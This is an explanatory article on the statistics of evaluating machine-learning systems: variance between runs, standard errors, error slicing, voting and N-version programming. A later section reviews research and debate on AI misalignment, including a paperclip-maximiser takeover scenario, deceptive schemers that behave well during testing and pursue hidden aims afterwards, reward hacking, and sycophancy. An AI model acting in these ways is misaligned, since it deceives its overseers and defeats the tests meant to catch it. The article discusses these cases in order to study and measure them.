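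Rounding changes a token only if two candidates are nearly tied. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found hardly any variation in token probabilities close to 0 or 1, and much more in those between 0.2 and 0.8. Long answers contain many near ties, and after one token changes, the rest of the text can change too. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, tested models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. One model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 points with bfloat16 numbers and zero with 32-bit numbers. The competition has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than three points. On a test of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was about one point.

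### Why a repeatable error is no rarer

Developers can make sampled answers repeatable by fixing both the seed and the order of operations. If Model B's developers do this, the model will fail the same 20 or so questions in every run, and anyone who repeats the test will mistake it for Model A. Its error rate is still one in five, and a different seed would produce about as many errors on different questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls fixing the seed brittle because it reduces variation only as long as the model stays exactly the same.

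Choosing the most likely answer can also make errors repeatable without reducing their number. Suppose a model answers two yes-or-no questions, with a 40% chance of getting the first wrong and a 60% chance of getting the second wrong. If it picks answers at random with those probabilities, it makes one error per run on average. If it always picks the more likely answer, it gets the first question right and the second wrong every time, which is still one error per run.

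Setting the temperature to 0 reduces the number of errors if the right answer is usually the most likely one. Model B is right four times out of five on every question, so it would make no errors on questions with one-word answers. It may not help with longer answers, because taking the most likely token at each step doesn't necessarily produce the best complete answer. One of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 31.4% of problems with its usual settings and 20.4% at temperature 0. Another did about equally well either way. Scores at temperature 0 still varied between runs, with standard deviations of up to 1.8 points.

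Fixing the seed helps developers reproduce a failure while they look for its cause, but they have to let the seed vary to measure random error.

Repeated runs can also agree closely on a wrong result. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) tested two methods of estimating how likely a model is to produce a particular rare token. Five runs gave nearly the same estimate for each token, but some estimates were wrong by a factor of ten or more. Differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variance in the errors.

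### The standard error of a test score

Even a model that never varies gets a score that depends partly on luck, because the test could have contained other questions. The standard error measures this uncertainty. If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, then

standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

If each answer is scored 1 when correct and 0 when wrong, the score on one question has a variance of p(1 − p), where p is the model's accuracy. Averaging over n questions divides that variance by n. For a model that scores 80% on 1,000 questions, the standard error is about √(0.16 ÷ 1,000), or 1.3 percentage points. A range of about two standard errors either side of the score runs from 77.5% to 82.5%, and ranges calculated this way would contain the true accuracy in about 95% of tests. Halving the width of the range would take four times as many questions.

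On 100 questions, the formula gives 4 points for both Model A and Model B, although their errors are so different. Wang separates the two sources of uncertainty:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Data variance comes from some questions being harder than others for the model, and prediction variance from the model giving different answers to the same question. Model A has a data variance of 0.16 and no prediction variance. For Model B it is the other way round. If each model answers every question k times, the standard error becomes

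√((data variance + prediction variance ÷ k) ÷ n)

With ten answers per question, Model B's standard error falls from 4 points to about 1.3. Model A's stays at 4, and only adding more questions can reduce it.

The margin of error must therefore include more than the scatter between runs. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) found standard deviations below half a point between three runs of one model, but warns that the choice of test questions is a larger source of uncertainty, which repeated runs cannot measure. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy" from "generalized accuracy". As the news site ExecutiveGov explains, the first is accuracy on the fixed set of questions, and the second is accuracy on the wider population of similar questions.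 Model A's benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%, but its generalized accuracy could easily be 75% or 85%.

The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions about 100 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage gets all ten questions about it wrong. The test then contains only 100 independent pieces of evidence, so the standard error is 4 points instead of 1.3. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that allowing for related questions could more than triple the standard error on real benchmarks.

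Developers can compare two models more precisely on the same test by looking at the difference in their scores on each question. Similar models tend to find the same questions hard, so much of the data variance cancels out. For a programming test with 164 questions, Wang calculates that the gap between two models would need to be 11 points to be convincing if developers ignored this pairing and used one answer per question. With paired questions and several answers to each, 2 to 4 points would be enough.

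Testing a model on more questions cannot measure the variation between training runs. When Ginjala and colleagues enlarged their test of accents from 2,333 recordings to 8,998, the margin of error for one model became nine times narrower, but the standard deviation between training runs with different seeds hardly changed.

### Grouping failures by cause

Repeated runs can show that Model A always fails the same 20 questions, but not why. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (Patterson, South and colleagues, July 2026), a guide for teams that extract data from medical records, recommends a formal error analysis. People read the cases where the system's output differs from the annotators' labels and look for the cause of each failure.

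Suppose a program searches medical notes for the ejection fraction, a measure of how well the heart pumps, and misses it in 100 notes. A reviewer might find that 40 of the missed notes use the abbreviation "lv ej frac", 25 give the measurement in a table and 35 have nothing obvious in common. Adding the abbreviation to the program's dictionary could correct 40 failures at once. If the program uses a language model, it makes sense to run it several times first and start with the failures that recur.

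A shared feature is only a suspected cause. The 40 notes may all have come from one clinic whose files are also badly scanned, in which case the scans could be the cause instead. The developers can check by adding the abbreviation and testing the program again.

### Measuring slices

Error analysis starts from failures that the test has already exposed. Measuring accuracy separately on slices, or subsets of cases that share a feature, can reveal a weakness that average accuracy doesn't show. The textbook chapter *Planning for Mistakes* describes a hypothetical obstacle detector for trains that is 99.99% accurate on average but consistently misses wheelchair users. This is possible if only one image in 10,000 shows a wheelchair user. A random sample of 10,000 images would then have a 37% chance of including no wheelchair users, so the developers would have to collect images of them on purpose.

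Kirouane and Petrocheilos divided their logic test into slices by whether the correct answer was "true", "false" or "unknown". A model that always gave the most common answer would have been right 67% of the time, so they measured accuracy separately for each slice and averaged the three figures, which reduces that model's score to 33%. In one case, changing the training seed cut accuracy on the "true" questions from 84.7% to 17.3% but left accuracy on the other two slices unchanged. The model had begun to answer "unknown" to the "true" questions, so chance in training had produced a systematic error.

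Small slices give imprecise results. A slice with 50 cases and an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 5.7 points. Training adds further uncertainty. Ginjala and colleagues' recogniser made the most errors on Black speakers, and its error rate for that group varied by 4.68 points between seeds. The usual margin of error for a single model was only 1.76 points wide, so a developer who trained one model could mistake an unlucky seed for a lasting effect of the design.

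A program can search for weak slices by trying many combinations of recorded features, such as "night and rain", and listing those with the highest error rates. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are 190 pairs, each with four combinations of values, which makes 760 slices. If the model were equally good on all of them, a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time would still flag about 38. To avoid acting on these false alarms, developers can search one half of the data and check the results on the other half.

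Some weaknesses involve features that nobody recorded. To look for these, a program can group failures whose inputs the model represents similarly, and people can then examine each group for a common theme. Neither kind of search can find a weakness if the test contains no examples of it.

### Changing one feature at a time

A model can perform badly on a slice of the data for several reasons, because features often occur together. For example, the system that treated snow as evidence of a bear could also have misclassified dogs in snow because of the winter light or the breeds that people photograph in winter. To separate these causes, a developer can cut the dog out of a picture and place it on a grass background. If the answer changes from "bear" to "dog", the background affected the answer.

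When a system samples its answers, a single changed answer could be due to chance. Suppose a recruitment tool rejects an application 20% of the time, and 30% of the time when the developer changes only the name of the university. With 100 answers to each version, the 10-point difference has a standard error of about 6 points, so it could still be due to chance. With 400 answers to each, the standard error falls to about 3 points, and chance is an unlikely explanation.

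Patterson and colleagues recommend a similar check for language models, which is to reword the instructions and see whether the errors change. They advise against treating a result from one set of instructions as a property of the model, because small changes in wording can shift accuracy substantially.

### Checking against an independent reference

All of these methods depend on knowing the right answers, so they cannot detect a systematic error in the reference answers themselves. If the annotators who labelled the test data followed the same faulty guideline as those who labelled the training data, the test will count the mistakes a model learned from that guideline as correct answers. Using a second AI model as the judge only partly solves this problem, since models that learn from the same data tend to make similar mistakes.

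The reference can also be unfair to the system if annotators read documents that the system never receives, a practice Patterson and colleagues warn against. The system then loses marks for omitting information it did not have, and its developers may look for a fault in the wrong place.

Measuring tools also need to be tested. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found six faults in theirs by running control experiments, and each fault had already led them to a false conclusion.

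### Why a larger test does not correct a flawed one

Suppose a car's sign reader is right 90% of the time by day and 50% of the time at night, and a quarter of all driving takes place at night. Its overall accuracy is 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50%, or 80%. But the developers test it only on daytime images:

| Daytime images in the test | Expected result | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 84% to 96% |
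| 1,000 | 90% | 88% to 92% |
| 100,000 | 90% | 89.8% to 90.2% |

The true figure of 80% is outside every range. A larger test only makes the developers more confident in the wrong answer, but even 100 night-time images would reveal the problem.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's test was very precise, with a standard error of about 0.0005 on a million flights from 2006. But when they tested the same programs on a million flights from 2007, only a third of the improvement remained. The agents' instructions also described one column as the scheduled departure time, but it contained the actual departure time, which nobody would know when making a forecast. The scores therefore don't show how well the programs could predict delays in advance, and another million flights with the same column would not fix this. Comparisons between the agents are still fair, because they all had the same information.

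Developers can also make a good test less reliable by using it too often. If they try 20 equally good versions of a model on 1,000 questions and keep the one with the highest score, they are partly selecting for luck. If each version has a true accuracy of 80% and their chance errors are independent, the winner would score about 82.4% on average. Patterson and colleagues recommend using a separate set of cases during development and running the final test only once.

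### What a test without failures shows

A system that passes every test may still fail in use. If its probability of failure is p, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 1,000 tests without a failure, developers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3 in 1,000. The same rule gives the 15,000 approaches needed to verify the runway-sign detector's limit of 2 misses in 10,000. Verifying aviation's limit of one failure per billion flight hours this way would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

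The bound holds only if the tests are independent and resemble real use. If a model always gives the same answer to the same question, asking it the same 1,000 questions ten times still counts as only 1,000 tests. If a sign reader passes all 3,000 of its daytime tests, the bound of 1 in 1,000 applies only to daytime driving. If it fails on half the signs at night, and a quarter of driving is at night, its overall failure rate could be 12.5%, or 125 times the bound. Conditions may also change after release, which is one reason to keep monitoring the system.

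### Random errors as a ceiling

Patterson and colleagues use "random" differently from measurement scientists. They call errors systematic if many failures share a cause, and random if each failure is different, as with novel misspellings, highly ambiguous phrases and extremely rare contexts. Correcting these one by one would require so many special cases that the system would get worse elsewhere. They therefore regard random errors as the "practical ceiling" of a system, and advise developers to document them and decide whether the remaining error rate is acceptable.

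A program that relies on a dictionary will miss the same misspelling every time, so the error is systematic by the test of repetition, though it is rare and takes a lot of work to correct. The advice is still sensible for programs made of handwritten rules, because if the 35 unexplained failures in the search for ejection fractions have 35 different causes, each new rule will correct one failure and may cause others.

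But the ceiling depends on the method, because one method can fix failures that have no common cause. For example, a program that matches words by similarity can recognise thousands of misspellings that nobody has listed. Repeated attempts can also overcome some errors that vary from run to run. The agent that solved 34.4% of problems in an average run could solve 52.9% in at least one of five attempts, although its users would need a way to recognise the successful attempt.

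Missing information limits how accurate any method can be. In medical notes, "PE" can mean pulmonary embolism or physical examination. If nothing in the note shows which is meant, any program can only guess.

A system can score higher than the rate at which annotators agree with each other, although Patterson and colleagues also say that this rate gives an upper bound on a system's performance. Suppose two annotators each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and make independent mistakes. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is 0.9² + 0.1², or 82% of the time. A perfect system would agree with each of them 90% of the time.

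### Hallucinations as a third category

A hallucination is plausible content that the source does not support, such as a drug that appears nowhere in a patient's notes. Patterson and colleagues regard hallucinations as neither systematic nor random, because the model generates them regardless of what the text contains, not because of a missing rule or an unusual input.

The word "hallucination" describes what is wrong with an output, while "random" and "systematic" describe whether the error recurs, so a hallucination can be either. Suppose a model reads the same note ten times and lists the drugs in it each time. If it wrongly includes aspirin in all ten lists, the error is systematic for that note. If two of the ten lists each include a different invented drug, the error is largely random. More generally, the mix of random and systematic failures in language models depends on the size of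 the model and the length of the task.

Counting hallucinations separately is still useful in practice, because reviewers who look only for information the system missed will not find information it made up. An invented drug may look reasonable to anyone who doesn't check the notes. Patterson and colleagues recommend auditing for both omissions and hallucinations.

They also recommend testing whether errors depend on the wording of the instructions, the length of the input or the type of information. This advice makes sense only if hallucinations have causes that developers can find. Developers could test the claim of independence in the same way. If a model often hallucinates aspirin for patients with heart disease, they could delete mentions of heart disease from the notes and run the model again. If it then hallucinates aspirin less often, the error depended on the text.

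## How language models' failures divide between bias and variance

Whether errors recur also matters in a dispute about the dangers of very capable AI. Many researchers worry that such a system might consistently pursue a goal its developers did not intend. In the standard example, a company tells an AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and the AI overthrows governments and covers the planet in paperclip factories. In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023), Sohl-Dickstein pointed out that this story assumes intelligent machines will be consistent, although intelligent humans often undermine their own plans.

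In a pilot test, five volunteers ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six ranked them by coherence, meaning how well their behaviour fits a single set of goals. The entries ranked as more intelligent tended to rank as less coherent. But the volunteers disagreed widely about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein noted that a crow may seem less coherent than a sea anemone only because people understand fewer of its actions.

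*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), which Sohl-Dickstein co-wrote, replaced these opinions with measurements. It examined whether capable models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by acting too inconsistently to serve any goal.

### Error-incoherence

Their measure, error-incoherence, is the share of a model's error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance ÷ (bias² + variance)

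The formula has no noise term because the researchers assume that every question has one right answer. They ask one trained model the same question repeatedly and measure the variance between its answers, rather than between models from separate training runs.

Models A and B from the previous section both answer 80% of questions correctly, but their error-incoherence is very different. Model A always fails the same questions, so all its error is bias and its error-incoherence is 0. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, Model B averages 0.8 on every question, which is 0.2 too low, so its squared bias is 0.04. Its variance is 0.16, so its error-incoherence is 0.16 ÷ (0.04 + 0.16), or 0.8.

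"Bias" here covers any consistent mistake. A model that always gives the same wrong date for a battle has high bias on that question, but this doesn't mean it is pursuing a goal.

### The experiments

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models, all from 2025. They also trained small networks for the last task in the table.

| Test | Task | Right outcome |
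|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Difficult multiple-choice science questions | The correct option |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 categories | The correct option |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 software problems | The code passes its tests |
| Model-written evaluations | Questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected | The option labelled as safe |
| Synthetic optimisation | Imitating a program that searches for the lowest point of a function | Reaching that point |

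They collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the science and general-knowledge questions, they took three answers with each of ten different sets of worked examples placed before the question, so some of the variance comes from changes in the prompt. Thirty answers were enough for stable averages over a whole test, but not for reliable figures on single questions.

### Longer reasoning and more actions

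Error-incoherence rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions, in every task and for every model. Hägele and colleagues call this their most robust finding. On one safety question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two options with almost every new answer, but the researchers chose that example because its variance was among the highest.

Harder tasks don't necessarily raise error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance. A hard question could lead a model to the same wrong answer every time, for instance through a common misconception.

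Models reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty might cause both the long reasoning and the inconsistent answers. To control for difficulty, the researchers split the answers to each question at the median reasoning length. Both halves were about equally accurate, but the errors were much less consistent in the half with longer reasoning.

Although this comparison holds the question fixed, it doesn't show that long reasoning causes inconsistency. A short argument may support only one or two of the four options, while a long argument can support any of them. The answers from long attempts would then vary more because of the question, whichever model answered it. An attempt may also run long because the model gives several options similar probabilities, which would also make its answers inconsistent.

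In another of the paper's experiments, the researchers raised the limit on how much a model could reason, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. This also suggests that long reasoning is not itself the cause of incoherence, because error-incoherence should then have risen.

Hägele and colleagues suggest that variation builds up over an agent's task unless something corrects it, and an agent often can't undo its actions. But accumulation alone would not raise variance's share of the error. If each step adds an independent random error with a variance of 1 and a constant drift of 0.1, then after one step the variance is 1 and the squared bias is 0.01. After 100 steps, both are 100, because the random errors partly cancel while the drift keeps adding up. Variance's share has fallen from 99% to 50%. Something else must cause any rise, such as early errors changing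 the later steps.

### Larger models

The results for model size are much less clear. Hägele and colleagues sorted the MMLU questions into five groups by how long a large Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on the easier groups but higher error-incoherence on the hardest group, because bias there fell faster than variance as the models grew. For example, if squared bias falls from 0.4 to 0.1 and variance from 0.2 to 0.1, variance's share of the error rises from a third to a half.

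In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) objects that the "Hot Mess" paper's summary gave too much weight to the hardest questions. For Google's Gemma 3 models, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups and rose only slightly in the fifth. RobertM regards the rises for Qwen3 as noise. Meta's Llama 3 models showed no rise even on the hardest MMLU questions.

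Sohl-Dickstein replied that two of the paper's three kinds of evidence clearly link greater intelligence with less consistent errors. But those two are the 2023 opinion survey and the synthetic task, so the evidence from full-sized language models is still mixed. In its revised blog post, the team now calls the relationship inconsistent and claims only that making models larger does not reliably make their errors more consistent.

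Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found a problem with the measure itself. When each answer is a single letter, the version of the calculation behind the main results on model size comes to roughly this, over a whole test:

error-incoherence ≈ answers that differ from the model's usual answer ÷ wrong answers

The "usual answer" is the one the model gives most often to that question. A question that a model always gets wrong in the same way adds to the bottom of the fraction and nothing to the top. As larger models learn to answer such questions, the share rises even if their answers vary no more than before. Here is an invented example in which two models answer 100 questions ten times each:

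| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions always answered wrongly, in the same way | 50 | 10 |
| Questions answered correctly 8 times in 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Questions always answered correctly | 20 | 70 |
| Wrong answers out of 1,000 | 560 | 140 |
| Answers that differ from the usual one | 60 | 40 |
| Error-incoherence | 11% | 29% |

The larger model makes a quarter as many errors and changes its answers less often, but its error-incoherence is almost three times as high.

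The same seems to have happened in the real data. Graham and colleagues applied four other measures to the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions, including how often two answers to a question disagree and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. All four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. The results on GPQA were similar.

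This does not make the original figures wrong. In the invented example, variable answers do account for a larger share of the larger model's remaining errors, and Hägele and colleagues say they care mainly about what the errors look like, not how frequent they are. But that larger share does not mean that the larger model behaves less consistently.

The finding about reasoning length holds up better. Accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer, which by the formula above should tend to reduce error-incoherence, but error-incoherence rose.

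### Networks that imitate an optimiser

Hägele and colleagues designed the synthetic task to test whether a model learns the right goal before it learns to pursue that goal reliably. They wrote a program that moves downhill, in steps of fixed length, towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function of four variables. They recorded 20,000 of its paths and trained networks of 47,000 to 5 million parameters to predict each next step. Each network then took 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points.

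The researchers counted the distance from the centre of a network's end points to the correct place as bias, and the scatter of the end points as variance. As networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, which the researchers take as a sign that the networks learned where to go sooner than how to get there reliably.

The networks always took the step they rated most likely, so the variance here is between starting points, not between repeated runs from the same starting point.

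RobertM objects that a small network that stalls halfway down lacks ability and is not misaligned, so its bias is not evidence about unwanted goals. Sohl-Dickstein answers that patterns measured in small systems often continue in much larger ones, and that such measurements are a better guide to superintelligent systems than thought experiments. That is a fair defence of small experiments in general, but all the training paths in this one led to the same goal. The networks therefore had little chance to learn a different goal, and the result can't show how often a model would learn one.

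### Whether inconsistent errors are less dangerous

The paper concludes that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The team's blog post gives the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry and lets the reactor melt down.

RobertM asks what is reassuring about a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its error-incoherence is almost 1, but that doesn't measure how large its errors are or what it might do. Sohl-Dickstein considers this much better than the reverse, since any wrong goal the model pursued would probably differ between copies and change over time.

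His answer is persuasive if the errors are about equally harmful. But suppose that in a year an accounting agent makes 990 scattered typing errors and ten mistaken transfers to the same fraudster. Then 99% of its mistakes are inconsistent, but the ten transfers could do most of the damage.

The two also disagree about deceptive schemers, models that behave well during testing in order to pursue a different aim later. RobertM says the paper in effect assumes they don't exist. Sohl-Dickstein replies that a schemer would count as a case of bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. That is correct by the definition, but a test would measure the bias only if it included the conditions under which the model acts on its aim. Without those conditions, testers would see only the model's ordinary mistakes, and its error-incoherence could be high. Testing the sign reader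 only by day had the same problem.

Varied behaviour can also serve a consistent aim. A good player of rock-paper-scissors chooses moves at random because a predictable player loses. Anyone who measured the variance of the moves rather than of the results would find the best player highly incoherent.

Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a well-defined right answer, which limits what it can show about open-ended goals or hidden objectives. In a comment on RobertM's article, a team member agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, because the paper studies only whether errors are consistent across repeated answers. The abstract on the conference page for *The Hot Mess of AI* still uses "incoherence", while a later version uses "error-incoherence".

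The paper also divides bias into the gap between what a model does and what its training rewarded, and the gap between what the training rewarded and what the developers wanted. Hägele and colleagues believe the second gap was negligible in their tasks, where models were rewarded simply for right answers. They worry that when developers specify the objective badly, this gap will become the main source of error as more capable models reduce the other errors towards zero. For example, if the reward favours agreeing with users, a model that pursues it more effectively will be more consistently sycophantic.

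### Tests of newer models

Later studies of agents also find a lot of inconsistency on long tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) ran a coding agent based on the model GLM-5.1 five times on each of 32 scenarios. The agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. The researchers had picked a mid-range model to get some variation to study, and a much weaker or stronger one would probably have had fewer mixed results.

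Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on customer service and on research tasks that involve web browsing and files. They ran each task five times and calculated

consistency = (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed. Consistency is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. It equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), so it depends on the amount of variance and not on its share of the error.

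All the models had low consistency, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. A simpler explanation for part of the result may be that a model too weak to do a task fails every time and so gets a perfect consistency score.

On short questions, by contrast, recent models rarely contradict themselves. Graham and colleagues wrote 175 clear questions with high stakes or an obviously desirable answer, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They asked each question 20 times and had another language model group the answers, putting two answers in different groups if no one could sincerely hold both. A model that split evenly between two incompatible positions on every question would score 2. The 16 widely used models tested, including GPT-5.4,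 Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, averaged 1.06.

That is compatible with the results for agents, because a short answer leaves little room for early differences to grow. The researchers designed the test to catch only glaring contradictions, and they warn that a good score does not prove that a model is coherent. The questions may also favour these models, since developers train them to answer many such questions in a fixed way.

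Models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave were much less consistent. When Graham and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 who it was, it gave the same account of itself all 20 times. A version fine-tuned to write insecure code gave five incompatible accounts. Researchers use such models as stand-ins for misaligned AI, but experiments on them may reveal little about a system that consistently pursues a wrong goal. Part of the inconsistency could be damage from the fine-tuning, since the insecure-code model's accuracy on a mathematics test also fell from 94% to 78%. But some other fine-tuned models contradicted themselves without losing any accuracy.

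### What follows for safety work

Hägele and colleagues find that variance dominates on long tasks, yet they recommend relatively more research on reward hacking and badly specified objectives, which are sources of bias. They reason that if models seldom develop consistent goals of their own, the consistent wrong goals worth worrying about are the ones that developers reward by mistake. Research on restraining a perfect optimiser with a goal of its own would then matter relatively less.

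On RobertM's reading, the experiments give no reason to change priorities, because they provide almost no evidence about systems much more capable than people. Developers would still need to search for hidden aims, even in models with high error-incoherence on ordinary tests.

The evidence justifies more work on the reliability of today's agents, such as repeated testing and limits on irreversible actions. Another of the paper's experiments confirmed that combining several answers also reduces variance. The evidence is too weak to justify reducing work on hidden aims, because none of the tests could have detected an aim that a model acts on only outside testing.

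Developers who want to make a model more consistent also need to know what flaws it already has, because the training can make them worse. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) studied methods that train a model to agree with itself, usually on its own answers and without human labels. They applied seven such methods to 108 models they had deliberately given flaws. The training usually reduced reward hacking but usually worsened sycophancy, which fell in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method.

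Africa and Mani had predicted this kind of difference. Misbehaviour that appears only with certain wordings or in some samples tends to disappear when a model is trained to answer consistently, whereas stable misbehaviour can become stronger. Selecting the model's preferred answers contributed to the rise in sycophancy. However, training the models on their own answers, even without selecting for consistency, produced much of the improvement in the less stable flaws.

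## What repetition, voting and redundant models can remove

Developers can also combine several outputs into one without changing the model, by averaging numbers or taking a vote. The outputs may come from repeated runs of one model or from different models, and engineers call either combination an ensemble. The benefit depends largely on whether the members make errors on the same cases.

### The variance of an average

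Take n outputs, each with a variance of σ², and let every pair have a correlation of ρ (the Greek letter rho). The correlation is 0 if the random errors of two outputs are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. The variance of the sum of the outputs is the n separate variances plus ρσ² for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs:

variance of the sum = nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²

Dividing the sum by n gives the average and divides the variance by n²:

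variance of the average = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)

Only the second part shrinks as n grows.

| Correlation | Variance left with 15 outputs | Variance left with unlimited outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 16% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 53% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 91% | 90% |

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) derives the same limit for votes. *Odds Law* (2026) expresses the limit as an equivalent number of independent voters, which can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ, where ρ is the correlation between voters. If ρ is 0.1, the vote shares of a thousand-member committee are about as steady as those of ten independent voters.

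A shared bias doesn't shrink at all, just as averaging more readings left the bathroom scale's 2 kg offset unchanged.

Hägele and colleagues tested the effect of averaging answers from OpenAI's o4-mini. They collected 320 answers to each science question in GPQA. For each group size up to 32, they compared ten separate groups of answers, averaging the probabilities that the model gave to the options within each group. The variance between groups fell as 1/n, where n is the group size, so groups of 32 had about 3% of the variance of single answers. The bias stayed the same. The correlation between answers to a question was zero because each was a fresh draw from the same model.

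Different models can share a bias too. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked psychology assignments from three British universities. All three models gave too many middling marks. On average, the machine marks were 11.6 points above the human mark for work that people had marked below 50, and 11.9 points below it for first-class work. Part of this gap may come from random error in the human marks, since every model will seem to under-mark an essay that a person marked generously.

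At every university, averaging the three models' marks was no more accurate than using the best model. But the best model differed between universities, and averaging came close to its accuracy without anyone having to guess which model to use. Adding 3.9 points to all of Claude's marks, an offset the researchers had estimated on other assignments, reduced its average error from 7.4 to 6.7 points. The models' marks were also bunched too close to the middle, which was harder to correct because spreading them out enlarged the models' other errors.

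### The jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet published the classic theorem on majority voting in 1785. It applies when a question has two possible answers and each voter independently chooses the right one with probability p. As the number of voters grows, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% if p is above one half and falls toward zero if p is below one half.

| Number of voters | Majority right if each voter is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each voter is right 40% of the time |
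|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 15 | 79% | 21% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

When the voters are repeated answers from one model, the probability p that an answer is right varies from question to question. For example, a model might be right 90% of the time on half of a set of yes-or-no questions and 30% of the time on the other half. Its single answers are right 60% of the time, but a majority vote over many answers gets the first half right and the second half wrong, so accuracy falls to 50%. Voting helps only on questions where a single answer is more likely to be right than wrong, and an average accuracy above 50% doesn't guarantee that for each question.

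When a question has many possible answers, the right one can win with much less than half the votes if the wrong votes are scattered. This makes voting useful in mathematics, where there are many ways to get a wrong number. In *Model Capability Dominates*, Nitarach (2026) had the open model gpt-oss-120b attempt 50 olympiad-level problems eight times each and took a weighted vote, which solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs. The competition's hosts found that the right answer appeared at least once in 20 attempts for about 45.5 problems. Some of the difference comes from the extra attempts, but sometimes the right answer was among the eight and lost to a more common wrong one.

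Nitarach also tried to make the voters' errors less alike by giving them different strategies, such as starting with small cases or working backwards. Three mixtures of strategies solved 38, 40 and 40 problems. Identical runs had a standard deviation of 1.7, so these scores don't show that mixing strategies helped or hurt.

The paper attributes the lack of benefit to errors that were already uncorrelated or even negatively correlated. Its estimate of the correlation doesn't support this explanation, because it is calculated from one problem at a time. For any problem with both right and wrong votes, the formula then gives −1 ÷ (n − 1), where n is the number of votes, regardless of how the votes split.

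### Programs written by separate teams

Engineers tested the assumption of independence on ordinary software long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification without talking to each other, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority output. If three versions each failed independently on one input in 1,000, the vote would fail on about three inputs in a million.

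In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers accepted it. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a well-tested reference program.

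Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) estimates that there would have been about 127 such inputs if the programs had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, each program had to check whether three points lie on a straight line. More than one student measured the angle at one of the points, remembering that an angle of zero means a straight line but forgetting that 180 degrees does too. Students at both universities made the same mistakes, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder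 for everyone. They stressed that they had tested versions of only one small program, and that voting might still improve reliability, though by less than if the versions failed independently.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI instead of students. They combined 23 models with three programming languages to produce 69 programs, and 48 of these passed the 200 tests. When the 48 were run on a million inputs, two or more failed on the same input 429 times, compared with an expected 115.

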